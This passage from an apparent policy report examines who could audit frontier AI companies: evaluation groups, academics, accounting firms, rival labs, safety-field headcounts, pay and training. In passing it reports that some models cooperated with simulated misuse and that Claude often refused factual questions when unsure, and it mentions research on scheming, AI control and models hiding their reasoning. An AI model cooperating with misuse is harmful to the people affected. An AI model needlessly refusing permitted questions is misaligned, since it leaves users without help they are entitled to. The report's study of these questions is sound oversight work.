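Academics have come closest to reviewing the whole industry through a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of independent experts, among them university researchers, grades the companies. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) let companies describe their practices to the panel in more detail. The experts can compare policies across the industry and notice what is missing from them, but they can't tell from a survey answer whether staff follow the policy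 it describes. The index shows that academics can judge policies, which would be useful in an audit, but it hasn't tested whether they can investigate a company.

### Former employees and rival companies

People who have worked at a frontier AI company know things outsiders cannot learn from documents, such as which internal tests staff distrust and where teams record awkward decisions. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials consider people from frontier companies well suited to evaluating models. Critics see such moves as evidence that the evaluators are too close to the companies.

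Former staff usually do this work inside one of the other groups, so their record is hard to separate from the group's. In an early example, the team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Its leader, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI. The team knew what to look for, but inside experience didn't make up for its limited access to the model. Such experience also goes out of date, and a former employee who last saw a company's training methods two years ago may now know little more about them than a well-informed outsider.

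Current employees of rival companies have the most up-to-date knowledge. In July 2026, Elon Musk told *The Economist* that the leading AI companies should discuss safety every few weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reported that Musk wanted them to review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Musk went further at a conference in Los Angeles in September. K-News' *Илон Маск предложил OpenAI, Anthropic, Google и Meta тестировать новые модели* (2026), citing CNBC, described a plan that would let competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the largest Chinese developers, run their own sets of tests on each other's models.

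Having frontier companies audit each other has advantages. Each company already has the testers, computers and test suites it needs, and a strong incentive to look for faults in a competitor's product. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in 2025, when they ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic's testers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, and OpenAI's found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure. Both teams were clearly competent and willing to report faults. But the models were already public, so neither company had to show the other an unreleased product.

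Pre-release testing would require that. Each company would learn how strong its rivals' next models were and roughly when to expect them, and could use a safety objection to delay a competitor. Musk has an interest here too, because he runs SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and would gain early access to the others. Companies could also agree to judge each other's models leniently. Curi reports that some people think the plan is unlikely to happen because competition is so fierce. The Chinese part of the plan looks even harder. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts did not expect a sweeping AI deal from that month's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

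Even if testing by rivals worked, it would produce evaluations, not audits. Auditors must read a company's training records and internal messages and interview its staff, and no company is likely to let a competitor do that. Rivals could more safely contribute their test suites for a neutral body to run without sharing the results with them. Anthropic is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which works closely with AI models but isn't competing to build the most capable one. According to Curi, a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who is clearly able but couldn't do a team's work alone.

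| Group | Main strength | Main weakness | Answers to | Example of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio) | Model behaviour and risk arguments | Little experience of formal compliance reviews; limited security resources | Boards and donors; investors as well at Apollo | METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
| University scientists | Deep knowledge of one subject | Time, secure facilities and access | Universities and research funders | Grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's index |
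| Government institutes | Testing with public backing | Exposure to political change | Ministers or agency heads | UK institute's cybersecurity tests of July 2026 |
| Accounting firms | Evidence standards and formal reviews | Knowledge of frontier models | Partners, clients and professional regulators | Deloitte's grading of Anthropic's bioweapons trial |
| Consulting and security firms | Risk management and protecting secrets | Usually, knowledge of frontier models | Owners and clients | Accenture's planned tests at Anthropic |
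| Former company staff | How a company works in practice | Knowledge that dates quickly; ties to the old employer | The new employer | Testing of GPT-4 before release |
| Staff of rival companies | The most current technical knowledge | Independence, and access to anything confidential | A competitor | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in 2025 |

### Mixed teams

The usual answer to these gaps is to combine groups. Suppose, again, that a company has promised not to release a model capable of serious cyberattacks until certain safeguards work. An accounting firm could list the steps the policy requires, collect dated records of each and check that the right person approved the release, but it would struggle to tell whether the hacking tests were hard enough to reveal what the model could do. An evaluation group could judge that quickly, but might not think to check whether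 the release was approved before the test results were in.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to set up such a team. The AI company can hire each firm separately, hire a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts to others. Accounting firms already subcontract to outside experts in specialised audits, so subcontracting would be familiar to them, and it might save the AI company some of the work of negotiating several contracts. Hiring the firms separately or as a consortium can leave employees unsure who is responsible for what. Under all three arrangements, shared responsibility can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for a mistake or to get a problem fixed.

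So far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen separate evaluators for separate tasks, which lets each group work on what it knows best. But a problem that no assignment covers may go unnoticed, and no group has to judge whether the company as a whole is keeping its commitments. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor to prevent this.

Homewood and colleagues include accounting firms in all three of their staffing options. The simplest uses a large accounting firm alone, a more ambitious one adds an evaluation group, and the fullest also adds experts in particular subjects. They rate accounting firms low on AI expertise, but the simplest option needs little of it because the firm would mainly read public statements and documents such as organisation charts. Their paper covers only whether a company follows its policy, not whether the policy is good enough to control the risk. An accounting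 firm could sensibly lead a review of compliance, but whether the policy is good enough is a scientific question, so a research group should probably lead that work, with accountants checking the evidence it relies on.

A version of the mixed approach is already on sale. Desai points to a joint offering from AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. The combination is a useful model, especially the repeated testing, but checking a business's agents is much less demanding than examining a training run at a frontier AI company.

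A mixed team also has more commercial ties to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers who don't sell the company other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. This would exclude some of the firms best suited to a mixed team, since large accounting firms sell consulting and several evaluation groups sell tests or monitoring software.

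## How many qualified people work outside the companies

Accountants, lawyers and penetration testers should be easy to find for a mixed audit team, because those professions are large. Far fewer people understand frontier models well enough to challenge a company's tests and risk argument. Most of them work in AI safety, a small field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, so an estimate of the supply of auditors has to start with the size of that field.

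### Counting the AI safety field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers did technical AI safety work in 2025, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The author listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff at each. The estimates were based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and the organisations' published work, and the author described the final step as "an intuitive guess". The totals therefore show the approximate size of the field, but are not precise enough to distinguish 1,100 people from 1,300.

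Much of the growth in technical staff since 2022 looks real. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs at organisations still active in 2025. Some of their staff came from older groups, as METR's first team did, so the field gained fewer than 243 from new organisations. The older organisations have 361 technical FTEs, more than the 300 estimated for the whole technical field in 2022. Either they have grown or the earlier estimate was too low.

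About a tenth of the people counted work at frontier AI companies. The technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and the non-technical list has 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind. That makes 110 inside the companies and about 990 outside.

Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. The author replied that the figures covered only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The author had inferred them partly from published research and agreed that they might be underestimates, since the companies had grown quickly. Any undercount matters little for the supply of outside auditors, because adding a missed company researcher would raise the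 total and the number inside the companies equally, leaving the estimate of 990 people outside unchanged.

Other objections do affect the outside figure. One academic pointed out that the post counts people at AI safety organisations, not everyone who does AI safety work. It leaves out university researchers who divide their time between safety and other topics, and those who work on safety full time but don't use the label. The same academic suspected that Chinese research institutes were a large gap in the count.

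The list also overcounts some groups. It credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The rest study AI ethics and other broad subjects. The author accepted that the figures for such institutes might be too high.

A reader proposed the largest correction after noticing that the author's figures for past years kept rising. The author's 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was below 50, but the estimate in the new post was above 100. The reader argued that if people are usually added to the data years after they join the field, the current figure might be too low by 50–100%.

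A change in method between the two posts weakens the argument. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 post assumed that each had always had its present staff. The 2025 post therefore counts DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010, when the company was founded. This inflates the counts for the early years, but it isn't evidence that the latest count leaves anyone out. However, the 2025 post also added organisations that the 2022 post had missed, so some undercounting is likely. Doubling the total is a reasonable upper limit.

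### The academic pool

Conference papers give a rough idea of how many researchers the headcount leaves out. A count published in 2026 used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, or 999 papers before that year's NeurIPS.

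The researchers then searched the papers' full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could retrieve, 150 had such a link, compared with five of nine in 2019. The organisations publish more every year, but most of the growth in safety papers has come from people with no visible connection to them.

That leaves 804 papers from 2026 alone by researchers whom a list of safety organisations could easily miss. The true number is probably somewhat smaller, because the search covered only the authors' affiliations on the first page and part of the acknowledgements. Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers is also hard, because a paper usually has several authors, some authors write several papers a year, and a doctoral student may publish once on safety and then move to another subject.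 Doubling the technical headcount would add about 600 people, or three for every four of these papers, which seems generous as an estimate of full-time safety researchers.

Most of this research is also only loosely related to auditing. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers since 2019, followed by alignment training, with 457. Monitoring, scheming, AI control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy model from doing harm) and tests of dangerous capabilities together account for 151 papers, or 6.5% of the total. The share rises to 27% if red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and work on safeguards are included. Counting conference papers understates the amount of evaluation work, because much of it appears only in reports and blog posts. Even so, few academics seem to have practised the skills an audit team would need most.

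The pool of academic researchers is large, but most of them are not trained to audit or inspect AI companies. An interpretability researcher could help an auditor decide whether a model was hiding its reasoning, and could probably learn to do more. But someone who has only studied public models has never had to work out which internal records a company should have kept.

### Staff at the main evaluation bodies

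The 2025 headcount lists only three organisations whose main work is evaluation: METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Together they had 100 full-time-equivalent technical staff. All three seem to have grown since.

METR's website names 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists 36 people, 27 of them technical. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's whole workforce at roughly 100 in May. The two figures may come from different dates, or the newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

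The institute is growing partly because the British government pays for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it has £66 million a year and that the government announced a further £120 million in October. AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes it as the world's largest team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks, though it has not many more than a hundred specialists.

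Its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had 10 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 headcount. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has lost staff, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, that sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

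The figures for the European AI Office are harder to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in late July, just before the Office gained the power to demand documents and access to models. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The evaluation unit would have had 74 staff if all of them had joined it, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times article from late September that gives the AI safety unit only about 40. The 38 may have been mostly the same team described differently, or they may have gone to other units or not yet started work. About 40 is the safest figure for now.

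| Body | FTEs in the 2025 headcount | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 36, of whom 27 are technical |
| Transluce | 15 | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 (50 technical, 25 non-technical) | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams |
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | 10 | – |
| EU AI Office | 50 (whole office) | About 40 in the AI safety unit |

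These six bodies have about 220 specialists, counting only technical staff where that figure is available and using 2025 headcounts for Transluce and CAISSI. Nearly half work for the British institute. The total leaves out smaller groups such as Redwood Research and SecureBio, and the EU unit's figure may include lawyers as well as engineers.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports 12,500 jobs in the British AI assurance industry. The employers it describes range from research institutes such as GovAI to firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty. But 12,500 is more than ten times the 2025 headcount of people in AI safety worldwide, so most of those jobs must involve more ordinary uses of AI. People in them could help review a company's procedures and records, but the figure overstates how many could audit frontier models.

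### Why headcount is not audit capacity

Most specialists at the evaluation bodies spend much of their time on work other than audits. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes separate teams for scheming research, governance and monitoring, the last of which includes Apollo's commercial product. The scheming team had made evaluations its "second priority", behind studying how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. This is a sensible choice for a research group, but it means that fewer than the 27 listed technical staff are available for audits.

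A small organisation can run out of people after taking on only a few engagements at once. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI used six evaluators. If all six came from Apollo's 27 technical staff, the pilot occupied more than a fifth of them. Four such pilots at once would occupy 24, leaving three people for Apollo's research and product.

METR also divides its time among several kinds of work. Its *Frontier Risk Report* drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, and METR had to build much of that material itself. Between March and June 2026, METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed company risk assessments, published software for running evaluations and studied how AI was changing software engineering. Some of this work makes later audits better or faster, and an organisation that stopped doing research would soon be using outdated tests. But staff who are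 developing tests have less time to interview a company's employees.

METR's hiring in that period also shows that an organisation's headcount can grow without increasing the total number of evaluators. METR recruited some people from leading doctoral programmes, who may well have been new to the field, but it also turned some of its contractors into full-time employees. This may have given the contractors more secure jobs and METR more of their time, but it added no new evaluators. The same is true when one evaluation group recruits from another.

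The UK institute lists seven areas of research, including cyber misuse, control of AI systems and AI's influence on people. If 100 specialists were divided evenly, each area would have about 14, and an audit of one company might need people from several areas at once. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

Experience also varies within these teams. According to The New York Times, the British institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. The institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their "development approaches", so the newspaper's account may be too broad. Either way, few outsiders have had the chance to examine a training run.

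Staff also need access to the models they are meant to test. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. Until then, the largest evaluation team in the world could not test new models, which is one of its main jobs, and hiring more people would not have helped.

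### A rough estimate of available auditors

One can estimate how many people could serve as auditors by starting with everyone in the field and removing those who lack something the work requires. The result depends heavily on assumptions, but it is still useful because it shows which assumptions matter and whether the answer is likely to be in the tens, hundreds or thousands.

The low case starts with the 2025 headcount of 1,100 people. It ignores growth since then, but it also doesn't correct for institutes whose figures are too high. The high case starts with 2,750 people. It assumes that the headcount missed half the field, which doubles it to 2,200, and that the field grew by 25% in the following year. That rate lies between the author's growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

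The low case assumes that 90% of qualified people work outside frontier AI companies, as in the headcount. The high case assumes 80%, because readers thought the headcount had missed many company staff.

The share with the needed skills is harder to judge. Organisations in the headcount that specialise in evaluation, AI control or AI security had 132 FTEs, 13% of everyone outside the companies. Some people at other organisations could also do the work, including governance researchers who can assess a safety policy. The low case assumes that 25% of everyone outside the companies have skills an audit team could use without long retraining, and the high case assumes 40%.

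The next step is to exclude people with disqualifying ties, such as stock in a company they would have to audit. The assumed proportion without such ties is 60% in the low case and 80% in the high case. Ties of some kind are common in such a small field. Researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on up to a tenth of the safety papers in the conference count, often as co-authors or mentors of outsiders. Co-authorship may not be reason enough to disqualify someone, but a strict rule that counted it could push the proportion below 60%.

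Security screening removes more people, at least for audits that involve secret information. The low case assumes that 70% could pass, and the high case 90%. Nationality may be a bigger obstacle than anything in a person's past, because the field is international and some clearances are open only to citizens. Foreign nationals can still do some government work; for example, an American leads the British institute's red team. Screening also delays people who may eventually pass. The US government's cybersecurity agency had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief, which is more than the combined specialist staff of the six evaluation bodies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). People can't start an audit while they wait, and some will take other jobs.

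Finally, the low case assumes that half of these qualified people would take a full-time auditing job, and the high case assumes 60%. Both figures may be optimistic, since companies pay far more and many researchers prefer to choose their own questions.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 1,100 | 2,750 | Low: 2025 headcount. High: assumed undercount and growth |
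| Outside frontier AI companies | 90%: 990 | 80%: 2,200 | Low: 2025 headcount. High: assumption |
| With the needed skills | 25%: 248 | 40%: 880 | Assumptions |
| Free of disqualifying ties | 60%: 149 | 80%: 704 | Assumptions |
| Able to pass security screening | 70%: 104 | 90%: 634 | Assumptions |
| Willing to serve | 50%: 52 | 60%: 380 | Assumptions |

The estimate is therefore between about 50 and 380 people worldwide. It covers only specialists in frontier AI who could start fairly soon, not people who might retrain over several years. An audit team could add accountants, lawyers and conventional security testers from much larger professions.

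The estimate of the field's size accounts for more of the gap between the low and high cases than any other step. The high case has more than twice as many people outside the companies, largely because it adds many academics and others whom the headcount may have missed. It also assumes that these people are as likely to have audit skills as staff at METR or Apollo. The topics of the conference papers suggest they are less likely to, so 380 is probably too high.

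Multiplying the fractions also assumes that they are independent, which can't be quite right. People who understand training runs have often learned about them inside a company, so the best-qualified candidates are the most likely to have disqualifying ties, which would make the true number smaller. But someone at a government institute may already have passed screening and accepted lower pay, so fewer people may drop out at the last two steps than the table implies.

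The six evaluation bodies provide a check on the result. They employ about 220 specialists, most of whom have relevant skills and have chosen to work outside the companies. For the low case to be right, three-quarters of them would have to be unavailable, even if no one else qualified. That is pessimistic but not absurd, given how much of their time goes to research, products and policy. A figure of 100 to 200 seems more likely than either extreme.

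Anyone who sets up a new auditing body will mostly have to hire qualified people away from the evaluation groups and government institutes that already depend on them, and those employers are trying to grow too. Apollo wants to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than 10 by the end of 2026. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to increase its enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030. Some of the 124 new staff would be lawyers and administrators. If all of them were frontier AI specialists, the expansion would require a third of the qualified people in the high case and more than twice the number in the low case.

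## Pay, careers and training

METR can't find enough researchers, even at high salaries. When Business Insider visited its office in Berkeley, California, in July 2026, METR had about 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said it could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but too few people could do the work. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited the questions the group could study, especially about models' internal reasoning.

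### METR's unfilled posts

METR has raised the pay it advertises by about 80% since late 2023. An advertisement from that time, dated by its mention of Anthropic's first safety policy as recent news, offered $158,000 to $276,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), which advertised a research post in March, offered $285,548 to $503,116. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers almost the same pay for running METR's tests.

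By September the top salary had risen again. METR advertised $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in cyberforensics, the work of finding out what happened on a computer system from the traces left behind. The figures come from *METR DFIR Role* by the security blogger Ottenheimer (2026), who mocked the salary and considers METR too dependent on OpenAI to investigate the company. But experienced forensic investigators already have well-paid work elsewhere, so METR may have had to offer this much.

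Staff numbers have risen much more slowly. The organisation had 35 people in July 2026, only four more than in its 2025 headcount, though it says it could afford to be several times larger. The March advertisement was still online in mid-June. This fits Barnes's account but is weak evidence by itself, since an employer who wants several researchers may leave one notice up all year.

METR's own requirements cause some of the shortage. It could grow faster if it accepted weaker candidates, though they might miss the kind of flaw it found in Anthropic's risk argument. The research and evaluation jobs are also on-site in Berkeley, which rules out people who can't or won't move there.

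Barnes's view that money is not the limit may not hold for smaller groups. Axios reported that soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development were both squeezing evaluators. METR is better known to donors than most evaluators, and it can afford to refuse donations from employees of frontier AI companies, who must be among the richest people interested in its work.

### What each kind of employer pays

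On salary alone, METR can compete with the companies. It describes its base pay as "competitive with top AI labs" and matches employees' pension contributions up to 8% of salary. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised $555,000 plus equity for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks. METR's cyberforensics specialist could earn a slightly higher salary in a role that doesn't involve running a department.

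METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR paid about as much as frontier AI companies but could not offer stock, as 金融界 reports. Shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary that comes with them. A researcher who earned $450,000 a year plus shares worth another $450,000 would lose half of that total by moving to METR at the same salary, and would usually also give up any shares that had not yet vested.

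A nonprofit has no shares to offer its staff. Apollo Research, as a for-profit company, could in principle offer its own, but shares in such a small business might end up worth little. An evaluator also cannot compensate by giving staff stock in the companies it examines, because they would then have a financial interest in the result.

Governments and universities pay much less than either. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000 (roughly $190,000). The General Schedule, the US government's main pay scale, had a maximum of $195,200 that year, about $90,000 below the minimum of METR's pay range for researchers. Early-career university researchers earn even less. The US National Institutes of Health set its stipend for first-year postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000, and many American universities use that figure as a benchmark in other subjects.

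| Employer and post | Annual pay | Equity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | $555,000 | Yes | December 2025 |
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,048–$578,583 | No | September 2026 |
| METR, research | $285,548–$503,116 | No | March 2026 |
| US government, top of the General Schedule | $195,200 | No | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical posts | £65,000–£145,000 | No | 2025 |
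| US university, first-year postdoctoral researcher (benchmark) | About $62,000 | No | 2025 |

The British institute has about four times as many technical staff as METR, and seems to have grown since 2025, even though METR pays more. In London, the institute competes with fewer employers who pay Californian salaries. It also covers more subjects than METR, so it can hire from a wider range of backgrounds. Some researchers probably accept lower pay to work in public service, or to get the early access to models that the institute usually has.

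Low pay makes it much harder for a public body to recruit staff, but not impossible. It will matter most when a government wants someone who could otherwise work at a frontier AI company in San Francisco, and an audit would often need such a person.

### A job without a profession

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring audits of AI developers. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) pointed out that the law described "a profession that does not exist". Unlike a young accountant, who can look up which exams to pass and roughly what a partner earns, someone who wants to audit frontier AI companies has no recognised qualification to work towards. There are also only a handful of possible employers, most of which depend on donations or a government's continued interest.

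Painter told Business Insider that with a clear regulatory system, more company employees might be willing to join METR and the field could grow very quickly. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A legal requirement for audits would give auditors steady work, and people might find it easier to leave a good job for a permanent occupation than for a series of pilot projects.

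Others expect slower progress. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) concludes that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), the term in US bills for licensed or approved private bodies that audit AI companies. Irwin adds that training more people may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor whose courses teach some of those skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Frazier thinks very few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about how companies govern themselves.

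Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one, given a concerted effort. For example, a bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If each evaluation took four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI did, an evaluator would have to start the next one as soon as the last ended, leaving staff no time to improve their tests or train anyone.

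Painter and Irwin may both be right, because they are talking about different sources of staff. Within months, regulation could attract people who already have the skills, but training newcomers takes much longer. An experienced security engineer might be useful on an audit after several months, while a new graduate would probably need several years before leading one. These are guesses, because there is no established training course to base an estimate on.

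Legislators have begun to allow for the delay. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were working on a bill that would build up IVOs gradually, with the government doing some of the work in the meantime. This helps only if the government has the staff, and CAISI, the small US federal evaluation centre, has been losing people. The government would first have to solve the same recruitment problem at an agency that pays less.

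### Moves between companies and evaluators

Hiring from a frontier AI company is the quickest way to get an experienced auditor. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Josh Engels, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was also moving into independent safety research.

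Neither move suggests that better pay would bring many more people. Benton left because of what the companies were doing, and had already decided to join METR before publishing that reason. Alarm about AI might therefore bring in more recruits than higher salaries would, but no evaluator can plan its hiring around resignations. Resignations may also come in clusters. Benton wrote about the decision sooner than planned because another researcher had resigned that week.

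A move like Benton's adds a person outside the companies but removes a safety researcher from where the models are built. Whether the public gains depends on how much that researcher could have changed from inside. If commercial pressure was overriding the company's safety staff, as Benton's account implies, losing one of them does little harm. If the researcher was about to fix a serious flaw in the company's monitoring, the loss could be greater than METR's gain.

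People also move among evaluators, research institutes and the charities that fund them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces some of these careers. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre and directed a philanthropic organisation's AI programme. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman's complaint is about independence, but these careers also show how few experienced people there are, since new organisations keep turning to people who helped run existing ones.

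Moves from evaluators to companies attract less attention, and nobody seems to publish a count. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's fellowship for people entering safety research. The company says more than 40% of the first group went on to work there full time. The fellows were trainees rather than established evaluators, but evaluation groups would like to hire people like them. A company can offer a promising newcomer a salary, shares and the most advanced models to study, often before an outside group has seen the person's work.

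### Ways to widen the supply

Governments and evaluators could bring in more people in several ways. There is little evidence that most of these methods work, and some only move people from one understaffed organisation to another.

| Route | Likely yield | Time until useful | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowships | About 12 junior evaluators from every 120 fellows | Three months' training, then a year or more on the job | Estimate from one programme's intake and the 2025 headcount |
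| University courses | Unknown | One to five years | A few existing courses, such as Frazier's |
| Secondments | One person each, lost to the lender for the period | Weeks to months | US law already allows them |
| Academic sabbaticals | Probably a handful of people a year | Up to a year's notice | Assumption |
| Retraining security staff | Possibly dozens a year | Several months | Large profession, but no known trial |
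| Retraining nuclear safety staff | Probably few | Several months for reviewing procedures | Similar habits of work, but no known trial |
| Public pay exemptions | Dozens at a well-funded institute | One to two years | Growth of the UK AI Security Institute |

MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, is probably the best-known fellowship. It planned for about 120 fellows in summer 2026 and says that around 80% of its earlier participants work in AI safety. If the same share of the new group stays in the field, 96 people will. In the 2025 headcount, 13% of the people outside the companies worked at organisations specialising in evaluation, control or security. Applying that share to all 96 gives about 12 people. Better offers from evaluators could raise that number, and recruitment by companies could lower it. The programme trains many people relative to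 the size of METR's technical staff, but almost all of them are junior.

University courses could eventually reach more people. Students in Frazier's law course can learn to read a company's commitments and examine its decisions, which auditors need to do, but they won't learn to test a model. A computer science department could teach testing but would struggle to keep the syllabus current. As Krywko reports, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and a student who starts a doctorate this year will finish it several generations of models later.

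Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another body, are much faster. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a US federal agency can borrow people from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, then extend the loan by two more. The borrowed person keeps their job at home and often their salary, which partly avoids the government's pay problem. But if CAISI borrowed three researchers from METR, the country would have no more evaluators than before. Secondments add to the supply only when the lender's staff weren't already evaluating AI, as with a university chemist or a bank's security engineer. AI companies could lend the most experienced people, but those people would be examining their own employer or its rivals.

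Sabbaticals also have the advantage of speed, and would draw on academics who do no auditing now. But they provide little working time. Five professors who each gave six months would do the work of two and a half full-time staff for a year, and each might need the first month or two to learn how the company works.

Security professionals are the most promising group for retraining. They already know how to examine logs, protect confidential evidence and tell a client bad news, and METR's cyberforensics post shows that evaluators want them. They would still need to learn how models behave. Other regulators also want them. Irwin notes that the US Department of Defense is setting up a system for private assessors to certify military contractors who handle sensitive information.

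Nuclear safety staff are used to safety cases and to operators who know more about the plant than they do. They could probably learn to check whether an AI company follows its procedures. They would find it much harder to judge the company's risk argument, because a frontier model's behaviour, unlike a reactor's physics, is not well understood.

Pay exemptions let a public body exceed its normal salary limits. The British institute adds a technical allowance to civil-service salaries, and at its top grade in 2025 the allowance exceeded the basic salary. The institute's growth suggests that this works, but it also required funding. CAISSI has only a fraction of the British institute's budget, so with an exemption alone it would pay staff more but employ fewer of them.

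### Why senior people are the hardest to find

Most of these routes produce junior staff, but evaluators have a greater shortage of senior staff. METR's pay offers reflect this. It advertises research pay of $250,000 to $450,000 and says it is open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

Inexperienced people can run tests or gather records for an audit. More experienced people have to decide what to ask for, notice when a company has answered a slightly different question, and defend unwelcome conclusions to people who know the system better. Outsiders have few chances to learn these skills, so the most direct way is still to work at a frontier AI company for several years. By then, a researcher may have to give up a large amount of stock and a senior post to become an auditor.

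Training junior staff also takes up senior staff's time. If an experienced evaluator can supervise three newcomers at once, an intake of 24 would need eight supervisors, or about a third of the technical staff METR lists, and those eight would have much less time for audits. A group that wants to grow quickly therefore has to cut back its work for a year or two, at a time when governments are asking for more of it.

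AI tools may make this imbalance worse. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face investigators repeatedly asked OpenAI to let their AI agents process more text, raising the limit from 40 million words or word fragments a minute to 400 million by the last visit. In another profession, junior staff would have done some of that reading. The investigators still had to judge whether they could trust the agents' reports, which was harder than the reading and beyond a newcomer's ability. If AI takes over the routine work, evaluators will need fewer juniors, but the juniors will also lose the tasks from which auditors usually learn.

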